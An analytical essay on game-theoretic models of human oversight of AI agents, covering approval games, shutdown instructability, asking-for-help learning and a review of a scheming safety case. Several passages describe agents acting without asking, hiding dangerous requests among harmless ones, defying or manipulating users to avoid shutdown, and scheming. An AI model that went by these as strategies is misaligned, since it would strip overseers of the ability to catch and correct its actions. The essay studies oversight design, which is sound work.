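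The bad equilibrium matters because training could lead to it. Overman and Bayati rely on a proof by Leonardos and colleagues that players in a Markov potential game approach a Nash equilibrium if each keeps adjusting their strategy to increase their own reward. But Leonardos and colleagues point out that a game can have several equilibria with different values, and their proof doesn't establish which one the players will reach.

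There is some reason to expect the good equilibrium, at least in simulations. Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners who explore usually settle on the equilibrium that is less risky when the other player may make a mistake. At these values, that is clearly the one where the agent asks and the human oversees, because an agent that asks while the human trusts loses only 0.1, while an agent that plays when the human would have overseen loses 49.9.

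In Tong's version of the game, overseeing lowers the human's payoff only if the agent asks, which makes the bad equilibrium easier to leave. "Always play, always trust" is still an equilibrium, but the human no longer loses anything by becoming willing to oversee while the agent keeps playing. Once the human is willing, the agent gains by asking in dangerous states.

### How much attention keeps the agent asking

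The agent may go on asking even if the human looks only occasionally. Let *q* be the probability that the human oversees in a dangerous state. A request costs c_ask and avoids the penalty λ with probability *q*, so asking pays if

*q* > c_ask/λ.

At the paper's values, the threshold is 0.1/50, or 0.002, one review in 500. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 0.136, which is 68 times as high. With overseers like them, an agent in a dangerous state would gain 6.7 on average by asking (0.136 × 50 − 0.1). Such overseers would therefore preserve the agent's incentive to ask but provide little protection, because most of its unsafe proposals would still go ahead.

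The human faces a similar calculation. If they can recognise dangerous states, overseeing there pays as long as the agent asks in more than 0.2% of them. But many overseers can't tell whether a state is dangerous until they have looked. Let *p* be the share of states that are dangerous and *a* the agent's ask rate. For a human who can't tell states apart, overseeing pays only if

*p*·*a*·λ > c_over.

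Even if the agent always asks in dangerous states, more than 0.2% of all states have to be dangerous.

The server-maintenance agent doesn't reach that level, because only one in 2,000 of its requests (0.05%) is harmful. If each request counts as a state, a review prevents 0.025 of harm on average (50/2,000), but the human loses 0.1 by doing it. A perfectly rational human, neither tired nor careless, would therefore stop reviewing and trust whatever the agent does. The agent then does best to play, so the only equilibrium is the one without oversight.

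The conclusion depends on how bad the harm is compared with the effort of a review. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, reviewing is worthwhile once a harmful action is more than 2,000 times as bad as the effort of a review. If a review takes half a minute, that threshold is about 17 hours of work. Losing a live database can easily be worse than that, so someone who would bear that loss should read every request. The paper sets its penalty for harm at 500 times the effort of a review, which would correspond to only about four hours of work.

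### Larger penalties and private costs

In an appendix, Overman and Bayati replace the strict safety requirement with a large enough penalty. Their Theorem 5 guarantees that every pair of strategies with the highest possible shared reward is safe if

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)·η).

The theorem assumes that any unsafe pair of strategies leads to an unsafe action with probability at least η. With costs of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 20/η, so a penalty of 50 meets the condition only if η is above 0.4.

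This theorem doesn't rule out "always play, always trust", because it concerns the best result the players can reach together, and they can be stuck in a much worse equilibrium. The margin also excludes small lapse rates. If a task passes through one dangerous state once, a human with a lapse rate of 1% lets an unsafe action through 1% of the time. For the theorem to cover that case, η can be at most 0.01 and the penalty has to exceed 2,000. At a lapse rate of 0.1%, the penalty has to exceed 20,000. No fixed penalty meets the condition for every lapse rate above zero.

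The condition is stricter than necessary in simple cases. In the table above, asking and overseeing is already the best joint result at a penalty of 50. But dangers far in the future need a higher penalty than the formula gives, because the model discounts later violations while the proof counts every violation at its full penalty. The theorem also treats the human's lapses as a choice that a penalty can discourage. If people lapse because they can't sustain their attention, raising the penalty λ only increases the recorded loss.

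Overman and Bayati also consider players whose rewards differ. Suppose each player's reward at every step is within κ of a common reward. If the agent does at least as well by dropping a request, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ). Each player's total over the whole game can differ from the common total by up to κ/(1 − γ), and the proof applies this bound four times, once for each player before and after the agent drops the request.

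With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the human could lose up to 40, which is four-fifths of the penalty for one unsafe action. With κ = 0.5, the limit is 200, or four times that penalty. These are worst cases, and the actual loss may be much smaller. The bound rules out a loss as large as one penalty only if κ is below 0.125.

The bound limits what the human can lose when the agent drops a request, but not what happens when the burden of reviewing leads the human to oversee less. If each review reduces the human's payoff by 0.5, a human who can't tell states apart has reason to oversee only if more than 1% of states are dangerous. Someone who spends time on every review but loses nothing if the company's database is deleted has no such reason to oversee at all.

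Overman and Bayati present their conditions as specifications for the oversight interface, which a designer can meet by setting the costs and penalties. This is realistic for the agent, because its designer chooses the reward it learns from. A designer can make reviews quicker for the human, or an employer can penalize the human's mistakes, but neither can set a person's costs and motives the way a designer sets an agent's reward.

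### Experiments with a trained overseer

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10 by 12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt corridors, then placed lava at three points on its route. Without oversight, the agent walked through all three. Two simple learning programs played the AI and the human. When the AI player asked and the human player oversaw, the system made a random move that avoided the lava. This rule represents a human who recognises danger but doesn't know the way to the goal.

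The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. At first, the AI player asked about half the time and the human player oversaw about half the time. Both rates ended at 28.2%. In another version, only the AI player was penalized for requests (0.05 each) and only the human player was penalized for reviews (0.5 each). Violations again fell to zero, with the AI player asking at about 40% of steps and the human player overseeing at about 32%.

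Overman and Bayati measured the first result in test runs in which each player always took the option it rated highest, so a player that oversaw 90% of the time in some state would count as overseeing there every time. The zero shows that the players had learned where oversight was needed, but the test runs exclude random lapses.

The second experiment used 144 tasks adapted from ToolEmu, a benchmark for AI assistants that work with e-mail, payment services and other tools. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each task into a map of about seven to ten states, typically with two or three risky ones. In one task, a user hosting a party asks the assistant to give smart lock access to everyone they invited by e-mail. The assistant has to work out who was invited and when the access should end. Proceeding without oversight carries an 80% chance of a penalty of 40 at the first step and a 75% chance at the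 second.

In this experiment, asking and overseeing each reduce the reward by 3. For the smart-lock task, Overman and Bayati put the expected reward at −32 with no oversight, about −18 with oversight at every step and about +21 with oversight only at the two risky points. The last figure seems to leave out some of the deductions and the chance that the task is halted. Calculated the same way as the figure for constant oversight, it is about +10, still the highest of the three. If the human always trusts, an agent that asks at both risky points gets −38, so it gains 6 by not asking.

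The higher penalties also mean that asking benefits the agent only if the human is more attentive. The chance of oversight has to be roughly 10% in the smart-lock task, compared with 0.2% on the grid. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 13.6%, only a little above the smart-lock threshold.

Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the AI and the human, and each learned separately from the shared reward. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky states and the human player oversaw at 99.8%. At safe states the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. The average reward on 30 tasks reserved for testing rose from around −20 to +8.4. If the misses were independent, about 0.8% of risky states would lack effective oversight, so the pair would not meet Theorem 2's requirement that this probability be zero.

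These results show that two learners can discover where oversight is worthwhile. They are weak evidence about people, because the "human" in both experiments was a trained program. The language model that played the human was told to oversee whenever an action was risky or the task needed clarification, and it already did so in about 85% of risky states when training began. It met risky states several times in every task and learned from a penalty when something went wrong. By contrast, the person overseeing the server-maintenance agent is rarely asked to approve a harmful action and may never find out that they approved one.

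Both experiments also started far from the equilibrium without oversight. In the grid experiment, the human player oversaw about half the time at first, while the agent stops gaining from asking only when that rate falls below 0.2%. The experiments therefore don't show whether training would move a pair away from that equilibrium if the human almost always trusted at the start. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

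The model also leaves out approval fatigue, although Overman and Bayati mention it in their lay summary. In the game, the thousandth request carries the same penalty as the first and doesn't make the human any less likely to oversee the next one. If requests did use up attention, the total penalty for a needless one would be more than 0.1, because it would also raise the chance that a later dangerous request got through.

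Whether an agent keeps asking real people for approval depends partly on whether it keeps learning. If it learned to ask alongside an attentive simulated human and then stopped learning, it would keep asking even if nobody read its requests. If it kept learning from its overseers' responses, it would start to ask less often once the chance of oversight fell below c_ask/λ. It would then be following the shared reward as the designer intended, but an overseer who later became more careful would have fewer requests to review.

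## When the human does not treat a request as a warning

The Oversight Game assumes that both players know everything relevant. In practice, an agent often knows more than its overseer, for example because it has just read thousands of lines of code that the overseer has never opened. Tong builds a version of the game in which the agent knows whether its proposal is harmful and the human knows only her own values. Even a conscientious human can then let a harmful action through, because she doesn't treat being asked as a sign of danger.

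### The robot and the damaged shelf

In Tong's main example, a warehouse floor operator with no background in robotics supervises a robot arm on wheels. The robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf with a fast, long-reach grasp. Its cameras and force sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the grasp will probably topple the stack into the aisle. The operator can't read the sensor data and sees only what happens afterwards.

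| Outcome of the grasp | Value to the operator | Chance if the bracket is damaged | Chance if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Robot drops the item | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |
| Pick 30% faster, no incident | +500 | 0% | 80% |
| **Average value** | | **−840** | **+430** |

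The operator believes there is a 30% chance that the grasp is hazardous, so she values allowing it at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and stopping it at 0. She therefore trusts the robot, and she would do so even if it asked, because she judges the grasp only by her prior belief. Asking carries a penalty of 100, while reviewing carries none in this example. The robot expects a request to change nothing, so it doesn't ask, and it carries out the hazardous grasp at an average loss of 840.

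Suppose instead that she knew the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request would then raise her estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and she would stop the grasp. The only loss would be the 100 for asking.

Tong gives a software example of the same problem. A chief executive with no technical background supervises a coding agent that proposes to rewrite the login system. The agent discovers that the change will expose a hidden bug and cause login failures under heavy use, but the executive would find out only from users' complaints.

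### When asking pays

The robot doesn't know the operator's values. Some operators might want the grasp to go ahead even with a damaged bracket. Let *b* be the probability, as far as the robot can tell, that this operator would want a hazardous grasp stopped. If she believes the request, asking saves 840 with probability *b* and costs 100, so it pays when

*b* > *b*\* = 100/840 ≈ 0.12.

In the example, *b* is 0.5, so asking about a damaged bracket gains 320 on average (0.5 × 840 − 100). The operator's earlier estimate of the danger doesn't appear in this threshold, because she no longer relies on it once she believes a request.

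An operator who ignores what a request reveals has only her earlier estimate, *q*, to go on. Stopping the grasp is better for her than allowing it if

*q* > *q*\* = 430/(430 + 840) ≈ 0.34.

The robot gains by asking the operator only if *b* is above 0.12 and *q* is above 0.34. At 30%, she is just below the threshold for *q*. Tong's region of avoidable harm is where *b* is above 0.12 but *q* is 0.34 or less. There the robot knows of the danger and would gain by asking someone who believed it. It doesn't ask this operator because she would let the grasp go ahead. An agent with a good safety record is more likely to end up in this region, since its overseer has good reason to put *q* low.

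The operator also has to notice a request before she can believe it. If her catch rate is *d*, the robot gains by asking when *b* × *d* × 840 is more than 100. With *b* at 0.5, *d* has to exceed 0.24. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers, 0.136, would be too low, so the robot would again act alone.

As in the original Oversight Game, the robot can't drop its own proposal. If it could, it would drop this one unless the operators who don't mind the hazard valued the grasp at more than 840.

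### Do people read requests as evidence?

In Tong's model, as in the Oversight Game, the robot and the operator choose simultaneously, so the operator has to work out in advance that a request would mean something is wrong. In experiments reviewed in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022), people often overlook what they could infer from an event if it happened, but draw the right conclusion once it has happened. For example, bidders make fewer such mistakes in auctions where they can watch their rivals than in sealed-bid auctions. Real overseers see the approval prompt before they answer, so they may do better than Tong's operator.

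When people do neglect what others' behaviour reveals, they can be slow to correct the mistake. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the winner is probably the bidder who overestimated it most, and bidders who forget this pay too much. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, note that bidders in laboratory experiments make this mistake even when the stakes are high and they have moderate experience, and that it diminishes only among extremely experienced bidders. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts professionally, did no better than students.

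Experiments with AI systems that hand difficult cases to people resemble approval requests more closely, and their results are mixed. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people judged images that an AI had declined to classify. They were right 60.4% of the time when they knew the AI had deferred to them and 57.4% when they didn't. The paper suggests that they took the deferral as a sign of difficulty and concentrated harder.

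By contrast, clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) missed more cases when an AI withheld its opinion on some conditions than when they had no AI. Some may have taken its silence as reassurance, even though they had confirmed in a knowledge check that the AI was expressing no opinion on those conditions. Clinicians who were new to AI did worse, while those with experience of it did not. Neither experiment asked people to approve an action, but together they suggest that an overseer won't automatically read a request as a warning.

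### Learning from bad outcomes

An operator who ignores requests can still learn from what happens after she lets the robot act. Tong models this by repeating the game with the same hidden fact in every round, so a dangerous type of grasp stays dangerous. Each outcome shifts the operator's estimate *q*, until it passes *q*\* and she begins to intervene.

The calculation uses log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), because each new piece of evidence simply adds to or subtracts from them. *L* is the distance in log-odds between her starting estimate and *q*\*. The information rate, η, is the average amount by which one outcome moves her towards the truth when the proposal is in fact harmful:

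η = Σ P(outcome | harmful) × ln[P(outcome | harmful)/P(outcome | safe)].

On average, she needs between *L*/η and (*L* + *M*)/η rounds, where *M* is the largest step towards the truth that a single outcome can cause. When *L* is large, the average is therefore close to *L*/η.

The formula doesn't apply to the warehouse, where a sound bracket never leads to a toppled stack or a dropped item. The first such accident would therefore prove that the bracket was damaged, and with a damaged bracket it would take only 1.1 grasps on average to happen.

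The formula does apply when safe actions sometimes have bad outcomes too. Suppose the server-maintenance agent keeps proposing the same clean-up script, and its overseer believes there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the script is unsafe. An outage follows 10% of runs if the script is unsafe and 2% if it is safe. Then η is about 0.084 and *L*, measured to the same threshold of 0.34, is about 6.9. The overseer would need an average of between 82 and 101 runs, including eight to ten outages, before stepping in.

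This kind of learning works only if people can survive the harm and try again. A company may be able to tolerate eight outages, but it can't recover the only copy of its database once it's lost. The danger also has to recur in the same form. If each harmful command is different, the overseer may become warier in general after an accident without learning which request to refuse next.

### Learning to believe the agent

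Alternatively, the robot can ask even though it knows that the operator will approve this time. In Tong's version, it asks in every round if the grasp is hazardous and never if it is safe. The operator has already decided how to respond in the current round, so the first hazardous grasp goes ahead and asking adds 100 to the loss. But she now knows from the request that the grasp is hazardous. From the next round on, she stops the grasp if she minds the hazard, and the loss per round falls from 840 to 100.

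If *b* is above *b*\*/γ, where γ is again the discount factor, this is better than never asking. With γ at 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.12 to 0.13. Tong leaves open whether sending these requests is better than waiting for accidents to change the operator's mind. Sending them does reduce the number of dangerous grasps the operator experiences to one. She would stop that one too if she could take the request into account before answering.

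The operator believes a request because she knows that the robot never asks about safe grasps, not because each request carries a penalty of 100. Tong assumes this policy instead of deriving it. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that shares the operator's goals, because asking about a safe grasp incurs the penalty and, if she responds to requests by stopping the grasp, may also forfeit a useful pick.

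### How rare requests have to be

Tong suggests making requests rare so that they carry information. In the running example, the server-maintenance agent makes 50,000 requests a year, of which 25 (0.05%) are harmful. If it asks about everything it does, a request gives the overseer no evidence of danger, and the overseer's estimate of the chance of harm stays at 0.05%. The share of harmful requests would have to be nearly 700 times as high before an overseer who intervenes only above 34% would step in.

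To reach that level while still asking about all 25 harmful actions, the agent could ask about at most 48 harmless ones. The overseer would receive 73 requests a year, about three every two weeks, instead of 200 a day. The agent would have to be over 1,000 times as likely to ask about a harmful action as about a harmless one.

That standard is hard to meet. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of harmful actions and mistakes only 1% of harmless ones for harmful. It would send about 520 requests a year, just over 4% of them for harmful actions. An overseer with a threshold of 0.34 would approve every request, even if she knew exactly how accurate the agent was. The other 10% of harmful actions would go ahead without a request.

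The threshold of 0.34 comes from the warehouse, where the harm is only about twice as large as the benefit. If a harmful action were 100 times as bad as a harmless one is good, the overseer should intervene once the probability of harm reaches about 1%, and requests would need to be only about 20 times as informative. Tong's operator also can't inspect the shelf, so intervening means stopping the grasp on suspicion alone. Someone who can open a folder before approving its deletion has reason to check it on much weaker evidence.

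### What a believable request takes for granted

Unlike Tong's robot, which can always identify a harmful proposal, a language model may fail to do so. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents act under risk, points out that the same request can be reasonable in one situation and unsafe in another, depending on whom it affects and whether anyone can still intervene. Many existing benchmarks score models on fixed risky scenarios, and a good score doesn't establish that an agent will detect when a routine command has become dangerous. An agent that misses the danger can't warn the overseer about it.

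The agent also has to truthfully report what it knows. If it wants its action to go ahead more than it wants to serve the operator, it can stay silent about the danger or hide the dangerous request among many harmless ones. An operator who has learned to count on the agent's warnings is then worse off than a sceptical one, because she takes its silence as evidence of safety.

### When both sides know something

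In the warehouse, the robot knows everything about the hazard. Garber and colleagues study the more general case in their Partially Observable Off-Switch Game. It keeps the options, the shared goal and the perfectly rational human of the original Off-Switch Game, but the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI can ask the human without penalty.

In the main example, someone wants to delete files with an agent's help. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which of the two versions the deletion code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

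| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Human has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Human has version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result over all four combinations is then 1.

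The human and the agent do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human gives the same answers as before, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth +3 and she would have refused it. The average payoff rises to 1.75, the highest possible, and only this arrangement achieves it. An agent that shares her goals therefore prefers to act without asking her half the time, even though she makes no mistakes given what she knows.

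Garber and colleagues also prove that always asking is among the best arrangements when the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, as in the original Off-Switch Game. They also prove that never asking is among the best when the agent knows everything relevant that the human knows, however rational the human is. Overman and Bayati consider this work directly relevant to overseeing agents more capable than their overseers.

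Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human may be wrong even when it gives her the best payoff in the model, because that payoff may not include everything she cares about. If it leaves something out, an agent that acts alone denies her the chance to object.

### What more information and communication repair

The agent doesn't necessarily ask more often when the human is better informed. In a variant of the file example with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks if the human knows only whether she has version 1 or 2. If she knows the exact version, it is best for the agent to run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33, but she sees half as many requests.

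Giving the human more information can even make the result worse if she, like Tong's operator, ignores what a request reveals. Another of the paper's examples has three equally likely situations, which can be read as three machines, and two equally likely scripts. Script A is worth +1, +2 and −4 on the three machines, and script B is worth +1, −3 and −4. Only the agent knows which script it has. If the human knows which machine it is, she approves only on the first, because the scripts average −0.5 on the second, and the average result is 0.33. If she knows only whether it is the third machine, she approves on both of the others. The agent then asks about script A and drops script B, which raises the average result to 0.5. Her more lenient approvals do no harm because the agent withholds the worse script, so the improvement depends entirely on the agent's judgement and goodwill.

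Communication helps most when the agent can tell the human everything it has observed before she decides. Always asking is then again among the best arrangements. In the file example, the agent would only have to say which type of code it has, and in Tong's warehouse, it would only have to say that the bracket is damaged. The human also has to understand and believe the message. Both are safe assumptions in a model where the players are rational and share the same goals, but a list of sensor readings would not help the floor operator much.

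Letting an agent send the human limited information can make it ask for approval less often. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which an agent that can send nothing beyond the request itself always asks. If the agent can choose between two messages, it does better to use them for the two rare situations in which the human's answer matters most, and to act alone in the common one. If each rare situation has a probability of 1%, the agent goes from asking every time to asking 2% of the time. The printed example contains a tie, because the agent gets the same average result by always asking and sending the same message in the common situation as in one of the rare ones. Small changes to the payoffs remove the tie without changing the conclusion.

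In all these games, more communication never lowers the best result the two can achieve together. But to reach that result, they may have to agree in advance on what each request means, and the paper proves that computing the best arrangement is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for all large cases. The model also attaches no penalty to messages or requests. If each request carried a penalty, as in Tong's game, an agent that could explain everything would still have reason to skip requests whose answer it could predict.

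## Safety claims that assume a reliable human

The people in Garber and colleagues' games never misjudge what they know. Other safety claims about AI agents depend on a similar assumption, which may appear in a definition, in one line of a proof or in a comparison with human employees. Without that assumption, a weaker claim sometimes still holds, and how much weaker it is depends on how often the human makes mistakes.

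### Obedience needs someone to give the order

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) studies an agent that a person can shut down. The agent acts, the human decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent complies or doesn't. The paper's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It could defy a request to stop by opening a new chat window, or steer the conversation so that the user never makes the request.

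Their main result uses three conditions. Nayebi's later proof that people benefit on balance also assumes the second and third:

- Obedience: if the human requests a shutdown, the agent shuts down with certainty, along with any other agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever what they know implies that continuing is worse.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

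An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and acts so that the human is always vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is beneficial, meaning that the average outcome for the human is neutral or better.

The proof covers each thing the human might know when deciding. If continuing is at least as good as shutting down, no shutdown is needed. If continuing is worse, a vigilant human requests a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. On average, the outcome is therefore never worse than a shutdown, and caution ensures that a shutdown is worth at least zero.

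Obedience alone doesn't give this result because it only covers what an agent does after a human makes a request. A chatbot that would stop when told to is still obedient if it has charmed the user into never telling it to. The server-maintenance agent may be willing to respect every refusal, but that makes no difference if its overseer approves everything. Caution prevents a different failure, in which an agent makes itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would keep it running.

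Vigilance also depends on what the human knows. The operator in Tong's warehouse allowed the grasp because, from what she knew, its average value was +49, so she counts as vigilant. The result holds for her, since +49 is the true average over sound and damaged brackets, but the robot still carries out every hazardous grasp. An agent can be beneficial and still cause disasters, as long as its good results outweigh them.

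If the human sometimes lapses, a weaker bound follows from the same proof, although Carey and Everitt don't derive it. Let *m* be the probability that the agent ought to stop and the human fails to order it, and let *s* be how much worse it is, on average, to continue in those cases. For an obedient agent,

average outcome ≥ average outcome of a shutdown − *m*·*s*.

The earlier risky action has a 10% chance of being worth −20. If the overseer lapses 86.4% of the time and otherwise judges perfectly, *m* is 0.0864 and *s* is about 20, so the bound is −1.73. The average calculated earlier, −0.83, is higher because the good outcomes offset part of the loss. At a lapse rate of 1%, the bound is −0.02, which many people would accept.

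Carey and Everitt nevertheless require the human to be vigilant with certainty, because they also want the human to stay in control if their values change. They call an agent non-obstructive if, after such a change, the human still does at least as well as they would with the agent shut down. They prove that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Any lapse in vigilance breaks the equivalence, because the human's new values could make the missed case arbitrarily harmful.

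An agent can also meet the vigilance condition by never doing anything the human would need to stop, since even an inattentive human then has nothing to miss. Carey and Everitt study a related property, shutdown alignment, which requires the agent to shut itself down whenever it should, whatever the human says. Together with caution, this makes the agent beneficial without assuming that the human is attentive, but the agent has to know what the human values. In the chatbot example, one such agent manipulates the user, works out what they really want and then does the opposite of what they ask. This serves the user well unless they wanted the agent to obey them.

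Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that pursues any goal subject to the three conditions. Applying it directly would require a description of the human's true values, and a designer who had one could simply have the agent pursue those values. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training an agent to explain the consequences of its plans or having AI advisers debate them, but expect some existing methods to fall short of making vigilance certain.

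### Learning from a mentor who also makes mistakes

An agent that can't count on someone to stop it could ask what to do whenever it meets something unfamiliar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, under certain conditions, such an agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the person it asks, and needs to ask less and less often. When the agent asks, that person, called the mentor, shows it what they would do rather than approving or refusing a proposal.

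A catastrophe here is any harm that nobody can repair. Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding one at step *t*, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The probability that an agent stays safe throughout a task is the product of its probabilities of being safe at each step, which can be far lower than their average. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a failure.

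The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of steps grows. They first prove that this is impossible in general, because some environments consist of many separate regions, and an answer about one gives no information about the others. An agent that rarely asks must guess in most regions, and over a long enough run it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

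The positive result therefore needs two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known class simple enough to learn from examples. The second is that when the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations.

The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, each a guess at how the mentor behaves. At randomly chosen steps it queries the mentor and reduces the weight of candidates that would have answered differently. At other steps it picks a candidate, favouring those with more weight. It then applies a familiarity test by searching its record for the closest situation in which the mentor chose the action that candidate proposes. If that situation is too far from the current one, it queries the mentor and adds the answer to the record. Otherwise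 it takes the action. The weighting limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity test limits how dangerous each one can be.

For example, suppose the server agent's mentor has deleted only temporary folders. If a candidate policy proposes deleting a folder that holds a live database, that deletion is very different from any on record, so the agent asks. This works only if the agent's description of a folder captures the difference. If it records only size and age, the database folder may look like a temporary one.

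Under the theorem, the questions may become rare only very slowly. If a single number describes each situation and all the unknown constants in the formula equal one, the limit on the number of questions drops below the number of steps only after about 40 million steps. At 50,000 steps a year, the server agent would take 800 years to get there. The agent may ask far less often than the limit allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The limit is even weaker when situations take more numbers to describe.

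The assumption of a reliable human comes from the definition of regret, which compares the agent only with its mentor. Suppose the mentor has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. The mentor's chance of getting through 50,000 steps without one is 0.7%, so an agent that was certain to cause a catastrophe would have a regret of only 0.007. To have a 99% chance of getting through the same 50,000 steps, a mentor would need a risk per step of about one in five million. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid a use if no such mentor exists.

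The model also requires the mentor to answer the same situation in the same way every time. Someone who would refuse to wipe a database in the morning but would do it without thinking at five in the afternoon doesn't meet this requirement. Because the agent stores the mentor's answers, one careless answer means that similar situations will pass the familiarity test from then on, and the agent may repeat the mistake without asking. In an approval scheme, a lapse normally lets through only one action.

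Asking for a demonstration might reduce careless answers, since the mentor has to supply an action instead of just pressing a button. But a mentor who accepts whatever default the software suggests would again only be approving.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that also have a task to do well. The average gap per step between the agent's reward and the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the rate at which the agent asks for help. An average is acceptable here because the mentor's reward is measured on a separate run from the same starting point. If the agent ruins its prospects early, it falls behind the mentor at every later step, and the average gap stays large.

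The mentor doesn't have to be optimal in this version either, so an agent that matches a poor mentor still meets the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues mention an earlier result by Kosoy in which the agent can outperform its mentor in the long run. That result requires the mentor to take only safe actions and occasionally the best one, so the agent can make up for a mentor's lack of skill but not for unsafe actions.

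### Adding human error to a robot's guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses statistics to decide when a robot should ask. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score. The scores may be badly wrong, so the robot can't rely on them directly.

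The designers first collect a few hundred example scenarios (400 in the paper) and label the correct option in each. From these they calculate a cut-off score that the correct option reaches in at least a chosen share of cases, 1 − ε. In a new scenario, the robot's prediction set contains every option whose score reaches the cut-off. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the human to choose, and the human stops the robot if none of the options is right.

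The method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that

P(the prediction set contains the correct option) ≥ 1 − ε,

provided that new scenarios come from the same source as the examples. The guarantee allows for an unlucky choice of examples, which Ren and colleagues limit to a 1% chance. It doesn't depend on how good the model's scores are, because a worse model produces larger sets and more questions. In their kitchen tasks, the robot's planner asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

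Ren and colleagues conclude from this that the robot completes at least a share 1 − ε of its tasks. Their one-line proof assumes that the human always helps accurately, so the robot fails only when the correct option is missing from the set. They name this assumption as a limitation and suggest modelling human error in future work.

A simple version of that correction is easy to derive. Let *r* be the share of tasks in which the robot asks, and let *e* be the share of those in which the correct option is available but the human picks another. The robot can now fail because the set is wrong or because the human is, so

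P(task completed) ≥ 1 − ε − *r*·*e*.

In the kitchen tasks, ε was 0.15 and *r* was 0.67. If the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time, the guaranteed success rate drops from 85% to 78%. Someone who picks one of two options without reading is wrong about half the time, which lowers the guarantee to about 52%. Without a human, the robot's plan was right in 62% of cases, so help from someone who doesn't read the options could leave the guarantee below what the robot achieved alone. The guarantee stays above 62% only if the human chooses wrongly less than about 34% of the time. The actual success rate could be higher than the guarantee, which assumes the worst about how the two kinds of error overlap.

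A smaller ε doesn't solve this, because the robot then asks more often. Suppose cutting ε from 0.15 to 0.05 raised the share of tasks with a question from 67% to 95%. If the human's error rate were 10%, the guarantee would improve from 78% to about 86%. If it were 40%, the guarantee would fall from about 58% to 57%. Even a robot that asked every time could guarantee no more than 1 − *e*, where *e* is the human's error rate.

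The task-completion rate also doesn't distinguish failures that do no damage from those that might. When the correct option is missing from a set of several, a careful human stops the robot before it does any damage, while a careless one picks a wrong option and the robot carries it out. Both outcomes count as failures, so the guaranteed completion rate could stay the same while harm increased.

The experiments do not measure human error. Ren and colleagues assume faithful help throughout, and in one experiment they simulate a person with firm preferences about food. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experimental evidence that people can make good use of such sets, which earlier studies had mostly assumed. But choosing among a few options differs from approving a dangerous command, because an overseer may not know what a script does, while a user usually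 knows which bowl they meant.

### A safety case that relies on ordinary oversight

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend.

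Google DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. It concludes that a misaligned model under similar oversight would need both the stealth of a top human and some awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes about four person-months of work trying to refute this argument, including a counter-case against its reliance on human oversight. The reviewers' most basic complaint is that the safety case doesn't say what the oversight consists of, including who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly anyone can step in and how they would shut the model down.

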